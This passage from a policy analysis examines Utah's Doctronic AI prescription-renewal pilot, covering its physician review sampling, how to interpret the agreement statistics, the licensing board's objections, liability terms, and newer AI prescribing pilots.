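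Some press reports differ from the agreement on how much review it requires. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, whereas the agreement specifies 250 patients in total. The state has since adopted something similar to what Medical Economics reported. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case in that phase.

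The change to separate groups is an improvement. Under the original rule, 250 patients would have covered about 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug. A drug that made up 1% of requests would probably have come up two or three times, and had an 8% chance of not coming up at all. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and women's health drugs. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before they are issued.

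A risky drug can still go unreviewed when it is grouped with common ones. The cardiovascular class originally included both everyday blood pressure pills and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Physicians could review 250 cardiovascular renewals without seeing one for flecainide.

The third phase has a different weakness. Its sample is 5% of renewals, so the number of cases reviewed depends on how many renewals the AI handles. If it handles 100 in a month, the sample is five cases, and finding no errors in five cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. At 2,000 renewals a month, the sample would be 100 cases, which would still usually miss a 1-in-1,000 error, as calculated in the previous section. The agreement doesn't require reviewers to check a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs.

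Doctronic also promises that a language model will check every patient interaction. That could help direct physicians to suspicious cases, but language models used this way are poor at detecting omissions, such as a question that the AI never asked.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. Converted to 100 typical requests, they look like this:

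| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
| … and the physician agreed | 66 (91% of 72) |
| … and the physician wanted more information | 6 (9% of 72) |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28 |
| … and the physician agreed that this was appropriate | 19 (69% of 28) |
| … and the physician thought the AI was too cautious | 9 (31% of 28) |

Fierce Healthcare also reports a figure of 97%, which is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians approved the renewal. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second physician looked at the case and usually thought the renewal was fine.

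Neither account gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that every disagreement had been rated as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Doctronic supplied the ratings, using a published scale. They are judgments of how much harm a renewal might do, not records of what happened to patients. By then, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, but the office concluded that the system's guardrails made harm to typical users much less likely.

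### Why agreement is weak evidence

These results are mildly reassuring. The AI passed more than a quarter of requests to a physician, and it was too cautious more often than a physician would have been. But the agreement rate doesn't measure how often decisions were correct, and several features of the pilot could have inflated it.

The 97% figure comes from a second review that apparently covered only the cases where the first physician had objected, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Suppose the second physicians had instead reviewed all of 100 recommended renewals and objected to nine, as the first ones did. They upheld about three of the first physicians' nine objections, so their other six would have been to renewals that the first physicians approved. Both physicians would then have approved only 85 of the 100.

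In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That could be true even if the reviewers' own agreement was weak. For example, two physicians could give the same verdict on 88 of 100 cases and still have a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.27. Matching that level of agreement would not be a demanding test for the AI.

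The reviewers also relied on information the AI gathered. If the AI didn't ask about dizziness, or a patient didn't mention a recent hospital stay, the physician probably wouldn't know about it either. The physician and the AI would then agree on a renewal that neither should have approved. To find such cases, reviewers need another source of information, such as the patient's full medical record or a phone call to the patient.

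The physicians worked for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to advance, so they were deciding borderline cases about their employer's product. That doesn't mean they approved renewals they thought were unsafe. The agreement doesn't require physicians to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. A physician who opens a completed renewal with a recommendation to approve it is working under conditions that produce automation bias. It would be easy to hide the AI's decision until the physician has made one.

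If physicians found no errors in the first 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3/250), or 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000. One confirmed error would raise that limit to about 1.9%. If physicians found no errors in the first 250 cases or in another 1,000 during phase two, the limit would fall to 0.24%. These limits assume that reviewers recognise every error and that later patients resemble the first ones. People who try a new AI service in its first months may be younger or healthier than those who come later.

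### What counts as passing?

The Doctronic agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it sets no numerical threshold for moving to the next phase. The state has said only that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. The state can therefore refuse to let Doctronic advance, but the agreement doesn't specify whether 91% would be high enough.

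Later agreements are more specific. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, and the Utah Department of Commerce has published that agreement's thresholds. Nolla Health's AI, which the state approved in October 2026, writes first prescriptions for acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two independent physicians |
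| Agreement needed to advance | No number | Over 98% | At least 95%, and no missed safety stops |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Long-term sample | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

Doctronic's 91% would fail both Legion's and Nolla's thresholds, while its 97% would pass only Nolla's. This comparison shows that a threshold means little unless the agreement also specifies whose verdict counts when two physicians disagree. It isn't a fair ranking of the products, because the drugs differ.

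A threshold of 98% is also easier to pass by luck than it sounds. In 250 cases, it allows at most four disagreements. If physicians would reject 3% of an AI's renewals in the long run, the AI still has about a 13% chance of passing. And if the reviewers work for the company, they know that a fifth disagreement will delay its product.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it has begun to cause harm. Without that assessment, patients can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

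The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The department noted that the board's role is advisory, but it invited members to look at the data and help assess future proposals.

For phase one, the state had the better argument. Suspending the pilot would have stopped the collection of evidence without preventing any unreviewed prescriptions, because there weren't any. But the board's objection is stronger for the later phases, because having physicians check every renewal now doesn't show that patients will be safe when physicians no longer check every one.

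Other doctors shared the board's worry. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, and its Utah chapter wrote to the board on 25 June to express concern about the pilot. Without rejecting AI in prescribing altogether, they urged the board to press for strong safeguards that preserve physician oversight. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards said at the June meeting that their guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and doesn't cover autonomous use. One board member observed that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to do it.

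A more favourable commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), called the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards. But TechTarget reports that its author, Michelle Mello of Stanford, found the contract unclear about who is accountable if the AI's mistakes injure patients. Mello, who is on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, also warned that companies may make large changes to a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

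Accountability was a problem. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state's AI office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The office now prohibits companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

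### Should the AI see the patient's medical record?

The office made that proposal in a memo mainly about another criticism, that Doctronic's AI could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a blood pressure drug last month, but not that a blood test last week found failing kidneys. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers three options:

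- **Require it.** The AI could renew a drug only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's record from another provider or the patient had a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one of those steps and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Change nothing.**

The office recommended encouragement rather than a strict rule, which it argued would hold the AI to a higher standard than ordinary renewals. Those often happen without a full record too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can give emergency refills without calling the prescriber.

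That comparison is fair but limited, as the memo acknowledges, because records matter most for chronic diseases, which the pilot treats. Two of the memo's other arguments are weaker. It warns that a strict rule would restrict access, and notes that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But under the strict option, those adults could still use the AI after a free video appointment. The memo also argues that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring recent laboratory results for the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which were both on the list.

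The office proposed those checks and the removal of flecainide after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the choice of drugs. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. The pilot's most useful lesson about sampling so far may be that critics could identify a dangerous drug by reading the list, whereas a random sample of renewals might have taken months to include a renewal of such a drug.

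### Does better access justify the trial?

The case for the pilot is that patients also come to harm when they can't renew a prescription. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The AI can respond in minutes at any hour, and the fee was $4 when the pilot began. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

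The AI could prevent only some of those deaths. Many people stop taking a drug because of side effects or because they feel well, and a quicker renewal won't change that. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, which includes not being able to afford the medicine. Nobody yet knows how many of Doctronic's patients would otherwise have gone without their drugs and how many would have called their doctor.

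This is a good reason to run a trial, but it doesn't tell us how much review the trial needs. In phase one, patients get most of the convenience while a physician still checks every renewal. Reducing the review would mainly save physicians' time, so the state should weigh that saving, and any lower price or shorter wait it brings, against the extra risk. The state can't do this yet. It acknowledged in its spring update that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Even then, a benefit may be hard to show because the pilot has no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way.

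### The pilots in October 2026

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after launch. Its first 12-month term ran until October 2026, and it needed a new state decision to continue after that. The state has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, which is overdue because the published results came from the company's own physicians. It has also formed a working group with the licensing board and asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

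On 5 October the state announced three more pilots: first prescriptions for acne, run by Nolla Health; prescription refills, run by August AI; and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, run by Expect Fitness (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually give patients medicines or care plans without human review.

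Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI diagnoses the condition and chooses the drug. The state has kept the risk low by limiting the pilot to adults with milder acne and to creams and other skin treatments. Patients pay from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A severe injury would have to be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians would then go back to reviewing every prescription. Doctronic's original agreement does not require this automatic return to full review.

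The state has also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). They have years of medical records for many of the state's patients, which Doctronic's reviewers lacked. With patients' consent, their physicians could take a sample of the AI's renewals, read the full record before seeing what the AI decided, and count how often it missed something that mattered.
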